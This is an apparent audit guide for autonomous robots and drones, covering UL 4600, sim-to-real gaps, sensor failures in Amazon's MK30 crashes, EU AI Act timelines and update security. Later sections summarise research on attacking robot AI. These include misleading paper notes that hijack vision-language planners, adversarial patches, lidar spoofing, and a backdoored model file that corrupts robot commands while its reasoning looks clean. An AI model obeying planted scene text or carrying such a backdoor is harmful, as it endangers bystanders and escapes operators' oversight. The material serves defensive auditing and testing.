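UL 4600, the American standard built around the safety case, is the nearest thing to an existing checklist for autonomous machines. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), used small self-driving road vehicles as its example. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the latest on sale in June 2026. It added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

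The standard applies to machines that operate without human supervision. It calls the thing under assessment the "item", which includes any infrastructure, services and support processes that affect safety. For a delivery robot, the item might include the mobile network and the depot that charges its batteries. The standard does not cover a human driver's vigilance or most details of information security, although it requires the developer to have a security plan.

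The standard's checklist consists of prompt elements, which are points the developer has to consider when writing the safety case, and they range from mandatory to recommended. One highly recommended prompt is to add up the machine's total risk, because many small risks can amount to a large one. UL describes the lists as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add their own items. The standard's requirements are together meant to be necessary for an acceptable safety case, but they may not be sufficient.

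The standard expects an independent assessment in addition to the developer's own review. The second edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) renamed the developer's review from "self-audit" to "self-assessment". An auditor who receives a claim of conformity should ask for both reports and find out who employed the independent assessor.

UL 4600 lets developers choose their engineering methods and the kinds of evidence that support their claims. Waymo called it "explicitly non-prescriptive" about the overall design process or safety method. This freedom suits a field where methods change so quickly that a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But it also means that two companies can both conform with evidence of very different strength.

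A more serious objection is that UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case decide what "safe" means. Under the standard, a machine is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case defines what is acceptable. Koopman and Widen point this out, and their criticism carries some weight because Koopman led the drafting of the standard.

San Francisco's robotaxis show that a company's definition of safety can leave out serious harms. Emergency services there reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later reported 74. Many of these incidents involved no dangerous driving. A company that counted only crashes could classify a robotaxi blocking a fire engine as safely stopped, although the delay might lead to someone's death. UL 4600 counts losses beyond injuries, including damage to property and the environment, and its prompts make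 unusual situations harder to overlook. An auditor should still compare the company's definition with the harms that bystanders, workers and emergency crews would recognise, before examining evidence that the machine meets it.

UL says that the standard covers autonomous machines in mining and agriculture and light drones, as well as road vehicles, but the first edition made no specific attempt to provide extensive prompts for machines other than road vehicles. An auditor of a humanoid robot would have to write many new prompts, for example about what happens when the robot falls on someone.

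### What audits of whole systems have covered

Davis and colleagues reviewed "system integration audits", their term for AI audits that examine how parts work together. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, three reviewers screened the titles and abstracts of about 2,800 documents. The final set contained 58.

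Only four of the 58 documents (6.9%) concerned robots with moving parts. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Healthcare was the most common field, at 34.5%. Fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor", and most of those didn't explain the auditor's position or qualifications.

The review sorts the places where integration can fail into three kinds:

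- between components of one system, such as a scanner that reports distances in millimetres to software that expects centimetres;
- between a system and its surroundings, such as a robot whose warning tone is too quiet for a noisy warehouse;
- between two AI systems, such as a language model that passes an ambiguous instruction to a robot's motion planner.

Davis and colleagues found that some audits presented as system assessments measured only the system's model. One audit of skin-cancer classifiers, for example, reported model measures such as sensitivity, the share of cancers detected. In aviation, engineers test at the same level as the requirement, so a claim about a whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. Few of the 58 documents covered qualities specific to integration. Six assessed whether parts were compatible, five whether a process had everything it needed, and four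 whether someone had clear authority to oversee it.

These counts describe the literature up to 2024. The reviewers considered only documents in English, left out international standards, and generally excluded evaluations that did not use the word "audit". They agreed on 82% of the first 50 documents, a figure not corrected for chance agreement. More audits of robots may therefore exist, but published examples are scarce.

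In *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) turned the Act's requirements on risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into audit criteria for a robot. They tried the criteria on robots that clean hospital ventilation systems in the EU. The robots use reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, guided by a score.

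Lucaj and colleagues identified several obstacles: the learned controller was opaque, responsibility was divided among several organisations, and success in simulation did not guarantee safety in a real duct. They concluded that existing audit methods, designed mostly for software that doesn't act in the physical world, are insufficient for such robots. They also found that starting the audit early in development helped both compliance and the system itself. This single deployment can't show how well the criteria would work on other machines, but the problem with simulation is common.

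### Why simulation and reality differ

Reinforcement learning often needs millions of attempts, which would wear out a real robot and endanger people nearby, so developers train and test in simulators. The reality gap affects training as well as testing, because a controller can learn to depend on details that exist only in the software. A cleaning robot might learn to brace itself against a simulated duct wall with perfectly even friction, then slip on the dust in a real duct.

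*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) compared agents on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. After 10 million training steps, an agent trained and tested in simulation scored about 11. One that received its input from the real world scored about 0.65, and one whose whole system was physical scored about 0.49. A high score in simulation can therefore be a very poor guide to what the same training method achieves with real equipment. The figures do not measure how far one agent's score drops when it leaves the simulator, because these were separate agents, each tested where it had trained.

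Simulator errors can also make a test record the wrong result for whether the robot succeeded. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, examined standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing robot models. In one attempt, a model called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one simulation step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, though the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the model.

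Zhou and colleagues traced such failures to the simulator's collision detection, which sometimes detected an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall when the two were not touching. On the can task, the typical false overlap was 21.5 millimetres. The simulator removed it in one 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of about 5.4 metres per second, enough to throw the can out of the basket.

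LingBot-VA made 260 scored attempts at five tasks involving containers and succeeded in 216, or 83.1%. The physics error appeared in 40 of the 44 failures and 19 of the successes, or 59 attempts in all. Without the error, the success rate would have been between 75.8% (197 of 260), if all 59 had failed, and 98.5% (256 of 260), if all 59 had succeeded. Replaying the affected attempts with the violent separation limited gave an overall success rate of 87.3%.

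This error mostly made models look worse than they were, but it could also help them, because a can sometimes landed back in the basket after being thrown. The benchmark also excluded starting positions in which its own scripted demonstration failed. On the can task it excluded 22 positions, and the same physics error appeared in 16 of those failed demonstrations. An auditor who saw only the final percentage would not know about either problem.

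Zhou and colleagues found that five models ranked similarly in the repaired simulator and on a real robot. This supports using simulation to choose between models, but it is weaker evidence that the best one is safe, since all five could be unsafe.

### Searching for failures

Ordinary benchmarks also don't test a robot thoroughly enough. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* using red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that cause failure. They gave an AI model a picture of the robot's surroundings and a brief task description, and asked it to write varied instructions that a user might give. The robot model then tried to follow these instructions in simulation. In some tests, the researchers gave the AI model the instructions that had caused failures as examples for the next round.

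In the CALVIN benchmark, a robot model called 3D-Diffuser succeeded on 90% of attempts with the original instructions and 53% with the new ones. In another benchmark, RLBench, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. Many instructions that made 3D-Diffuser fail also made a second robot model fail.

Some of the new wording was awkward, though, such as "Rotate the position of the red block toward the right", which might puzzle a person too. An auditor who repeats this kind of test should ask several people to carry out the instructions, to check that each one is clear and possible.

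Later work tests more than wording. *RedVLA* (2026) extends red teaming to physical risks, and *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) generates many different environments to find difficult ones. Zhou and colleagues also point to two newer benchmarks, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, in which models often failed to keep their high scores when objects, layouts or camera images changed. The 2024 percentages describe models that are now old, but auditors can still use the method, changing one condition at a time and recording where performance collapses.

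### What to ask of each kind of result

When reviewing a benchmark score, the auditor should ask how closely the benchmark's tasks resemble the approved task, which attempts the developer left out, and whether the developer trained the model on similar examples. It also helps to know whether an attempt that caused harm could count as a full success, such as when a robot knocks over a lamp before delivering a cup.

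For simulation results, the developer should provide the simulator's version and settings, recordings of failed runs, and a set of matching tests on the real machine. The auditor can choose some of those tests without warning and ask the developer to predict the results first. If the simulator predicts a stopping distance of 1.1 metres and the robot takes 1.6 metres, the other simulated stopping distances need correction before anyone relies on them. Accurate braking predictions don't show that the simulator models reflections from shiny packaging correctly.

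Field results avoid the reality gap, but they depend on what is counted. By September 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of them, less than 0.4%, were without a human driver. The larger total is good evidence about a system with a trained person ready to take over, so an auditor should ask for the two totals separately.

A clean record also proves less than it appears to. If a robot has a chance *p* of failing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of *n* successes in a row is:

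(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives *p* close to 3/*n*. So after 600 passes around raised forks without a collision, a failure rate of 1 in 200 is still plausible by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, a robot that met raised forks ten times a day could hit them about every 20 days. If all 600 passes involved the same forklift at the same height, the evidence is even weaker.

### Which machines EU law covers, and from when

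Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces. Annex I lists existing product laws. If one of those laws requires a third-party conformity assessment for a product, AI is high-risk when it is that product or a safety component of it.

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

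The Digital Omnibus on AI also changed how the AI Act treats machinery, which includes most industrial robots. The Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly to high-risk AI covered by the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into that regulation, including duties on logs and incident reports. The European Parliament had wanted the same change for all the product laws, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the final text made it only for machinery.

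| Machine with high-risk AI | Main product law | How the AI requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot or factory humanoid | Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Through additions to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot | Medical-device law | Directly, through the AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Delivery drone | Aviation law | The Commission takes them into account when it writes aviation rules | No fixed date |
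| Robotaxi | Vehicle-approval law | The Commission takes them into account when it writes vehicle rules | No fixed date |
| Robot that identifies people by their faces at a distance | Depends on the machine | Directly, through Annex III of the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |

The ventilation-cleaning robots that Lucaj and colleagues audited probably count as machinery, so auditors who reuse the criteria from that audit will need to check the legal references.

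Whether a robot's AI is high-risk may depend partly on how the manufacturer describes it. A component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the 2026 regulation's preamble, the provider determines the intended purpose, and functions meant solely for efficiency or convenience do not qualify. A manufacturer might therefore describe a route planner as a way to save time. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and the failure of a planner steering a 600-kilogram robot could easily do so. An auditor should compare the manufacturer's description with what happens when the component fails.

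Older designs get a grace period that depends on when the first unit went on sale. If a surgical robot goes on sale in July 2028, its manufacturer can keep selling units of the same type and model after 2 August without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A unit built in 2030 could therefore be legal without having gone through the assessment. Its auditor needs the date the first unit went on sale and a list of every design change since.

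## Sensing trust: when the machine may act on what its sensors report

A machine can match its specification in every part and version and still act on a false reading. Sensing trust is how far a machine is justified in acting on what its sensors report at a given moment. It depends on the action as well as the sensor. One doubtful echo is reason enough for a warehouse robot to slow down, because slowing down needlessly loses only a few seconds. A delivery drone needs much better evidence that it has landed before it switches off its propellers.

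### Four ways sensing fails

| Failure | Example in the warehouse | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | The scanner seizes up and keeps sending the same distances | Runs of identical readings in the log; the robot's response when the auditor unplugs the scanner |
| Degraded sensor | Dust covers the scanner's window, low sun dazzles a camera, or a knock bends a bracket | Calibration records over several months; a measurement of a target at a known distance |
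| Deceived sensor | Someone places a misleading sign or pattern in view, or sends a false signal into the sensor | A different kind of sensor, or footage from outside the robot; tests in which specialists attempt the deception |
| Accurate reading of an unfamiliar scene | The camera takes a sharp picture of a worker carrying a mattress, and the model labels it as stacked goods | The raw picture and a person's description of it; a list of what the training data covered; tests with objects outside that list |

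In all four cases, the robot may estimate that the aisle is clear, so an auditor also needs the raw readings. The remedies differ too. Cleaning the lens won't help a model whose training data included no pictures of a person behind a mattress.

The forklift's raised forks fit none of these groups, because the robot had no sensor at their height. An auditor can find such gaps by comparing the space the sensors cover with the space the robot and its load pass through.

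To measure how often perception goes wrong, testers observe the same scene with the machine's own sensors and with a reference system, then compare the results. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of error: the machine misses a road user, gets its speed or position wrong, or gives it the wrong label. Under UL 4600, a developer who claims acceptable perception must support the claim with at least the rates of missed objects and of "ghost" objects that aren't there.

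A low average miss rate can hide a much higher rate in some conditions. Suppose a robot fails to detect a person in 100 of 10,000 encounters, a rate of 1%. If all 100 misses happened in the 500 encounters with low sun, the miss rate in low sun is 20%.

### The MK30 crashes

On 16 December 2024 Amazon was testing new software for its MK30 delivery drone, which flies without a pilot, at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. One drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres) it cut power to its propellers, and the fall destroyed it. Four minutes later a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Nobody was hurt.

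RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the probable cause in US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record WPR25LA063 as "An improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. The NTSB also told the New York Post that the drones had wrongly registered a landing, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025). The false altitude triggered the shutdown routine in the air, though the routine itself apparently worked as intended, since a drone on the ground should stop its propellers.

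The earlier model, the MK27, also confirmed landings with squat switches, two metal prongs on its underside that moved inwards when the drone touched the ground. Amazon removed them from the MK30. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal, cites three people familiar with the matter who said the switches might have prevented the crashes. One of them said the MK27 had three landing sensors, the two switches and a lidar (a laser distance sensor), and registered a landing only if two of them agreed. At 217 feet neither prong would have touched anything, so if both switches were working, a false lidar reading should not have been enough to register a landing.

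Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. It said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors, and that regulators had validated the design. Part of this objection is sound, because switches can fail too. If mud jammed both prongs, their false readings could override a correct lidar reading. But if a substitute for the switches was already working on 16 December, it did not stop either drone from shutting down. If Amazon added one afterwards, that suggests the earlier design needed it. Amazon said it now uses several sensor inputs to rule out such accidents but declined to describe how the system works, so an auditor would have to see the system itself.

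Accounts of the weather conflict. Bloomberg, which had reviewed NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The NTSB record lists visual weather conditions, a category based on visibility and cloud that does not exclude light rain. The final report deserves more weight than press accounts of earlier documents, although FLYING's summary of it is second-hand. The rain story also appears in DroneDJ, which took it from Bloomberg, and in OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, but neither adds support.

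The disagreement affects what an auditor would test. Someone who accepted the rain account might spray the lidar with water, see that the drone still flew properly, and stop there. In both accounts, the software change was at fault, so the auditor should compare the altitude from each new version with a measured height, in dry air as well as in rain and dust. Rain may have degraded the sensor by confusing the lidar, or the software may have turned good echoes into a bad altitude. In the second case, the hardware may have worked perfectly, but the drone still effectively had a broken sensor, so an audit of a sensor has to include the software that interprets its signals.

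Dust was another problem. Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025, explaining that dust in the Phoenix area could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, give the drone a wrong altitude reading. It said it had never had an actual safety issue with the sensor, presumably referring to customer deliveries, since the two drones had already crashed at the test range. The US aviation regulator approved changes to the altitude system on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April.

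### Why two sensors may be only one safeguard

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Suppose a drone has two altitude sensors, and each gives a false reading once in 1,000 landings. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000 landings, or one in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects both. The chance of a joint failure becomes

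βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is each sensor's failure rate and β is the share of failures with a common cause. The first term is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The second is less than one in a million, so it hardly matters. A fleet that makes 1,000 landings a day would have a joint failure about every ten days, when the independent calculation promised one in nearly three years.

Adding a third sensor with the same weakness barely helps. All three would fail together once in a billion landings if their failures were independent, but the shared cause keeps the rate at about one in 10,000.

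The 10% is only an illustration, and testing can rarely replace it with a measured figure. To show with 95% confidence that the sensors fail together no more than once in a million landings, a company needs about three million landings without a joint failure. Most claims of very high reliability therefore depend on multiplying the sensors' separate failure rates, and the auditor has to examine the assumption that the sensors fail independently.

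That means looking for single events that could affect both sensors. The sensors might share a power supply, a clock, a mounting bracket, a software library or a technician who calibrates both with the same faulty target. Amazon describes designing out one such weakness, a power source that feeds both a component and its backup. Using different types of sensors removes some shared causes of failure but not all. For example, thick fog can blind both a camera and a lidar.

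The auditor should ask for tests in which sensors report false values within their normal range. Amazon describes stopping one of the MK30's motors in flight and disabling its main flight computer to see whether the backup takes over. These are valuable tests of parts that stop working. An altitude sensor that keeps reporting but gives a false height of zero is harder to catch, because nothing appears to be missing.

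How software combines readings from two sensors also depends on which mistake is worse, so no single rule suits every action. If either sensor can make a warehouse robot stop, the robot misses fewer obstacles but makes more needless stops. If both sensors must agree before a drone cuts its propellers, a single false reading can't bring it down, but the propellers may keep turning after it lands.

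### Experiments in deceiving perception

An attacker can deliberately create a common cause of failure, or choose the one condition in which a sensor fails. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks on driverless vehicles into those that alter the scene, for example with patterns on a road sign, and those that inject a signal directly into the sensor.

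An attacker can use a laser to add a false object to a lidar's data or suppress the echoes from a real one. *ATLAS* (2026) simulates both attacks on Waymo's public driving data, with more than 460,000 lidar snapshots from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each. Some false objects move with the vehicle, and others stay fixed, like a parked car. Because the drives are recordings, the benchmark can measure detection errors but can't show whether a vehicle would have crashed.

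An object hidden from a sensor can cause a crash only if the rest of the control loop fails to correct the error. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes one way this happens. The lidar misses the object, the combined estimate also misses it because it relies mostly on the lidar, and the planner steers into the object. Even a clear camera image of the object offers little protection if the software gives the lidar far more weight. An auditor should therefore ask how many sensors the machine has and how its software weights them.

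Patterns in a camera's view can disrupt robots that turn pictures and instructions directly into movements. In the simulations of *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), specially designed patches made the robot model OpenVLA fail in every run of every task group. Random patches gave failure rates 24 to 64 percentage points lower, but still higher than with no patch. So an ordinary sticker might make a robot fail without any attacker, and an auditor can test for that without special skills.

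*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes similar tests on a real robot that did not use the inner workings of its model. Every run with a patch failed, but there were few trials. The paper also explains why attacks generally work less well on real robots than in simulation. For example, smoothing the robot's movements can partly make up for a bad decision.

Written text is the simplest way to deceive a robot. Many robots now plan their actions with a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text together. If the model treats a note on the table as an instruction, whoever wrote the note can redirect the robot without touching its software. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on photographs of a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. Each model was told to put fruit in the blue basket. The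 researchers tried 20 misleading notes and one harmless note with each model, in three table layouts and with three wordings of the command. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials.

| Model | Trials in which the misleading note succeeded | After an instruction to ignore text in the scene | After a separate check of the plan | After software masked all text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
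| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The harmless note never changed the result, so what the notes said mattered. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked either. Notes that claimed authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. More detailed commands did not reliably prevent this. The overall success rate against Gemini rose from 21% with the simplest command to 41% when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, because some notes could then rewrite the rule.

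In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note. The cameras had therefore captured it, and a sharper lens or a second camera would have supplied the same misleading text. The system failed to separate its operator's commands from other text. Masking all text blocked every attack, but it would also stop a robot from reading a medicine label or a shelf number.

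No robot moved in these trials, and all three models are now old, so the percentages don't describe current machines. The experiment is more useful as a design for an audit because it includes a harmless note for comparison and repeats each condition.

Other researchers have tested text attacks in physical settings. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% in tests with a few models and a vehicle, at distances of 1 to 5 metres. The attacks needed larger text at longer distances. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites an earlier attack called CHAI, which succeeded more than 87% of the time in experiments with real robots.

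These figures are not a sound basis for ranking sensors or machines. One experiment may count a wrong label as a successful attack while another requires a failed task, and Curran and colleagues found that researchers rarely establish whether an attack makes a vehicle do anything dangerous. The rates also apply only when someone attacks, and Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, a separate review of humanoid security, knew of no major public case of a cyberattack on a humanoid. They also found that researchers usually test sensor defences against one type of attack at a time, so a good result may not hold against an attacker who targets the camera and the lidar together.

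### Calibration records

Calibration means comparing a sensor's readings with a known reference and correcting the difference. Even a small error can cause a collision. If a knock tilts the warehouse robot's scanner upwards by 5 degrees, its beam passes over a box 30 centimetres tall until the robot is about 1.1 metres away. Fully loaded and at top speed, the robot needs 1.43 metres to stop, so it hits the box even though the scanner works perfectly and the brakes meet their limit.

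A useful calibration record lists the sensor, its software version, the reference, the permitted error, the date and the error measured before any adjustment. Many technicians might write down only the final value, which is nearly always good. If a scanner was 5 degrees out and the technician corrected it to zero, an auditor who sees only "0 degrees" won't know that the robot may have been unsafe for weeks. With the error before adjustment, the auditor can work out which earlier trips and tests are now in doubt.

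The auditor should also compare the calibration dates with the maintenance and incident records. A collision, a new bracket or new sensor software can invalidate a calibration, even if the next one isn't due for months.

### Cross-checks between sensors

Between calibrations, the machine can compare its sensors with each other and with basic physics. If a robot's wheels have turned far enough to cover 2 metres but the scanner shows no change in position, the wheels may be slipping or the scanner may have frozen. A drone at 66 metres can't be on the ground a tenth of a second later, since even free fall takes about 3.7 seconds. Software that checks for this can reject a sudden jump to zero, but not a false altitude that falls at a normal landing speed.

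Cross-checks work only for things that both sensors can detect. A warehouse robot's wheel counts and laser distances can agree to the centimetre while it drives into raised forks that neither sensor detects. For each hazard, the auditor should ask which two sensors could detect it and how large a disagreement triggers a response. The auditor can then shift one sensor by a known amount and check whether the machine responds.

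### How old a reading may be

A staleness limit is the maximum age of a reading that a machine may still use. Suppose the robot reliably detects obstacles 2 metres ahead and needs 1.43 metres to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, it covers the remaining 0.57 metres in 0.38 seconds, so a reading older than that could come too late for it to stop, even if the obstacle is stationary. The limit has to be shorter if people may be walking towards the robot.

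Maps and site surveys also go out of date. On 1 October 2025 two MK30s hit the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of investigation records, gives the timeline:

- Around 6:58, Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from a rooftop and found no obstruction. Crews did this twice a day, in the morning and around midday.
- Between 7:30 and 8:00, workers erected the crane.
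- At 9:49, the crane operator felt the first drone hit.
- At 9:56, the second drone left the delivery centre.
- At 9:58, the second drone hit the crane.

The morning scan was probably accurate, but it was out of date within about an hour. Amazon's tests had included a crane in the flight path, so a record of testing against a type of obstacle doesn't guarantee that a drone will avoid it on a real route.

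A time limit alone may not be enough. The second drone took off seven minutes after the first collision, even though the sudden loss of the first drone was good evidence that the route was no longer clear. An operator can also set a rule that such an event invalidates the last survey until someone has checked the area again.

### What to do with a doubtful reading

When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, so the developer has to decide in advance what the machine will do. Continuing to use the last good value with no time limit is dangerous, because a frozen reading looks like a stable situation.

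The robot may not have to stop. If dust reduces its reliable detection distance to 0.8 metres, it can slow to 1 metre per second, at which speed it stops within 0.7 metres even when fully loaded. If the distance falls further, it has to slow down again or stop. A drone would fall if it stopped its motors in the air, so when its altitude is in doubt, it is safer to keep the propellers running while it checks other sensors. A separate monitor may also block a motor shutdown.

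A machine's fallback can depend on the same sensor that is in doubt. FLYING describes the MK30's "safe contingent landing", in which the drone switches to vertical flight and uses its onboard perception to look for a clear spot. This is a reasonable response to bad weather or a blocked delivery area, but if the fault is in the perception system, the landing may depend on the part that has failed. The auditor should ask what happens in that case and request a test.

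The threshold for stopping can also be too strict. If a robot stops 50 times a day because of dust, its operators will be tempted to loosen the threshold or tape over the warning light. The auditor should therefore check the number of false alarms, every change to the threshold, and the reasons staff gave for each change.

### Audit items for sensing

These checks need a closed area, with the propellers removed or the machine restrained where a false reading could cause dangerous movement.

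| Question | Evidence to demand | Check | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one false reading trigger a dangerous action, such as cutting power in flight? | A list of dangerous actions and the sensors each depends on; tests with believable false values | Feed a false but normal-looking value to one sensor at a time | The action goes ahead, or the list is missing |
| Could one event mislead two sensors that the safety case counts as separate? | Diagrams of power, software and mounting; the calculation of joint failure | Trace shared parts; disconnect a shared supply; expose both sensors to the same dust, water or glare | A shared cause that the calculation leaves out |
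| Have the sensors stayed within their permitted error? | Calibration records with errors before and after adjustment; dates of knocks, repairs and software changes | Measure targets at known distances and heights | An error beyond the limit, no record of errors before adjustment, or no recalibration after a relevant event |
| Does the machine respond safely as a sensor gets worse? | Detection distances with dirt, rain and glare; the threshold for each response; false-alarm records | Cover the sensor in stages and measure detection distance, speed and stopping distance | The machine moves too fast to stop within its remaining detection distance, or its fallback needs the failed sensor |
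| Does every reading, map and survey have a justified age limit? | The limits and their derivation; events that cancel a survey early | Delay or freeze a sensor's data; add an obstacle after the last survey | The machine uses out-of-date information, or no limit exists |
| Can text, patterns or false signals in the scene change what the machine does? | Tests on the current version, including combined attacks, harmless comparisons and all failed runs | Have specialists repeat a sample and add new cases | Any dangerous movement, or results only for an older version |
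| Does the machine detect people and objects that differ from its training data? | Rates of missed and ghost objects for each operating condition; a summary of the training data | Present unfamiliar objects and dummies that the auditor chose, and compare the machine's estimate with outside footage | A missed person or obstacle within the distance needed to stop, or only an overall average |

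## Update paths: who can change the machine, and what is rechecked

An audit describes a machine as it was when tested, and one update can make the results out of date. The MK30 drones, for example, crashed after Amazon loaded new software. An update path is any way someone can change the software, model weights, maps or settings on a machine. Most robots have several, and some don't look like software updates.

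| Route | What someone could change on the warehouse robot | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, the software inside motor controllers, sensors and other parts | Braking force, motor speed limit | Manufacturer or parts supplier |
| Model weights, the numbers a model learned in training | What counts as an obstacle | Model supplier |
| Maps | Which aisles are open | Operator |
| Thresholds and other local settings | How close an obstacle must be before the robot brakes | Integrator or operator |
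| Cloud settings, held on a company's servers | Top speed or tasks, for the whole fleet at once | Manufacturer or operator |
| Maintenance port | Potentially any of the above | Whoever has the cable and the access |

Maps and settings can matter as much as code. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi got into trouble at a flooded stretch of road. The same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, Waymo changed its weather-related controls and its maps. An auditor who tracked only the main software version could easily miss such changes.

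Maintenance access needs the same scrutiny. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) points out that a person who can rewrite the firmware could alter safety limits or switch off protective functions. Attackers can also use model files. *SoK*, a 2026 review of robots that run on large AI models, describes an experiment in which a small add-on file for a language model contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger. The backdoor worked more reliably when it corrupted the structured commands sent to the robot than when it corrupted the model's written reasoning, so reading the reasoning is not enough to clear a model file.

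For each update path, auditors have to check both whether someone without permission can change the machine and whether an authorized change by the manufacturer can leave it worse than before. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, lists corrupted packages, incompatible versions and configuration errors among the failures that can happen without an attacker.

### How a robot recognises a genuine update

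Manufacturers usually protect updates with a digital signature. The manufacturer's software computes a short fingerprint of the update file and signs it with a private key. The robot holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Before installing the update, the robot computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If someone has altered the file, the check fails and the robot should refuse the update.

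A checksum, which people sometimes confuse with a signature, gives weaker protection. It catches accidental damage, but anyone who alters the file can calculate a new checksum for it.

Anyone who steals the private signing key could sign updates for the whole fleet. Careful manufacturers therefore keep the key inside a hardware device that signs files without revealing it, and require two people to approve each release. The robot should also check its software every time it starts, a process called secure boot. Otherwise, someone with access to the maintenance port may be able to bypass the installer by writing directly to memory.

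Old versions are a problem because their signatures remain valid. If version 8 fixes a security flaw in version 7, an attacker could reinstall the genuine version 7 and exploit the flaw. To prevent this, the robot rejects any version below a minimum number, which it stores in memory that nobody can reset to an earlier value.

That protection can conflict with recovery from a bad update. Many machines keep two copies of their software. They install the update over the spare copy, restart, run a self-test and return to the old copy if the test fails. A robot can't return to the old copy if it raises its minimum version before the new software is shown to work, but if it never raises the minimum, the old, flawed version can still be installed. A sensible compromise is to raise the minimum after a trial period, and the auditor should ask how long that period is and who decides.

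*From bits to atoms* also recommends attestation after an update, in which the machine sends cryptographic proof of the software it is running. This would show, for instance, that one of 200 robots was not running the new version. Neither attestation nor a signature can show that the new version is any good. If a supplier delivers a model with a backdoor and the manufacturer signs it, every robot will accept it.

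### What researchers found in commercial robots

Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used an AI agent under human supervision to examine a robotic lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk, and a window-cleaning robot. They reported 38 vulnerabilities. The exoskeleton's updates had a checksum but no signature. The window cleaner's update service accepted unsigned test data. The mowers all used the same credentials to reach the manufacturer's server, so the researchers gained access to at least 267 of them and could send them commands.

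Most of these researchers work for Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, and they rated the severity of the flaws themselves. They didn't confirm every flaw with a working attack, but they did confirm the shared credentials and the window cleaner's missing signature check, which matter most here.

Shared keys also appear in more expensive machines. In an earlier paper in the same series, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found identical built-in keys on every unit of the Unitree G1, a humanoid. They also called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found one key across all units of Unitree's Go2 robot dog.

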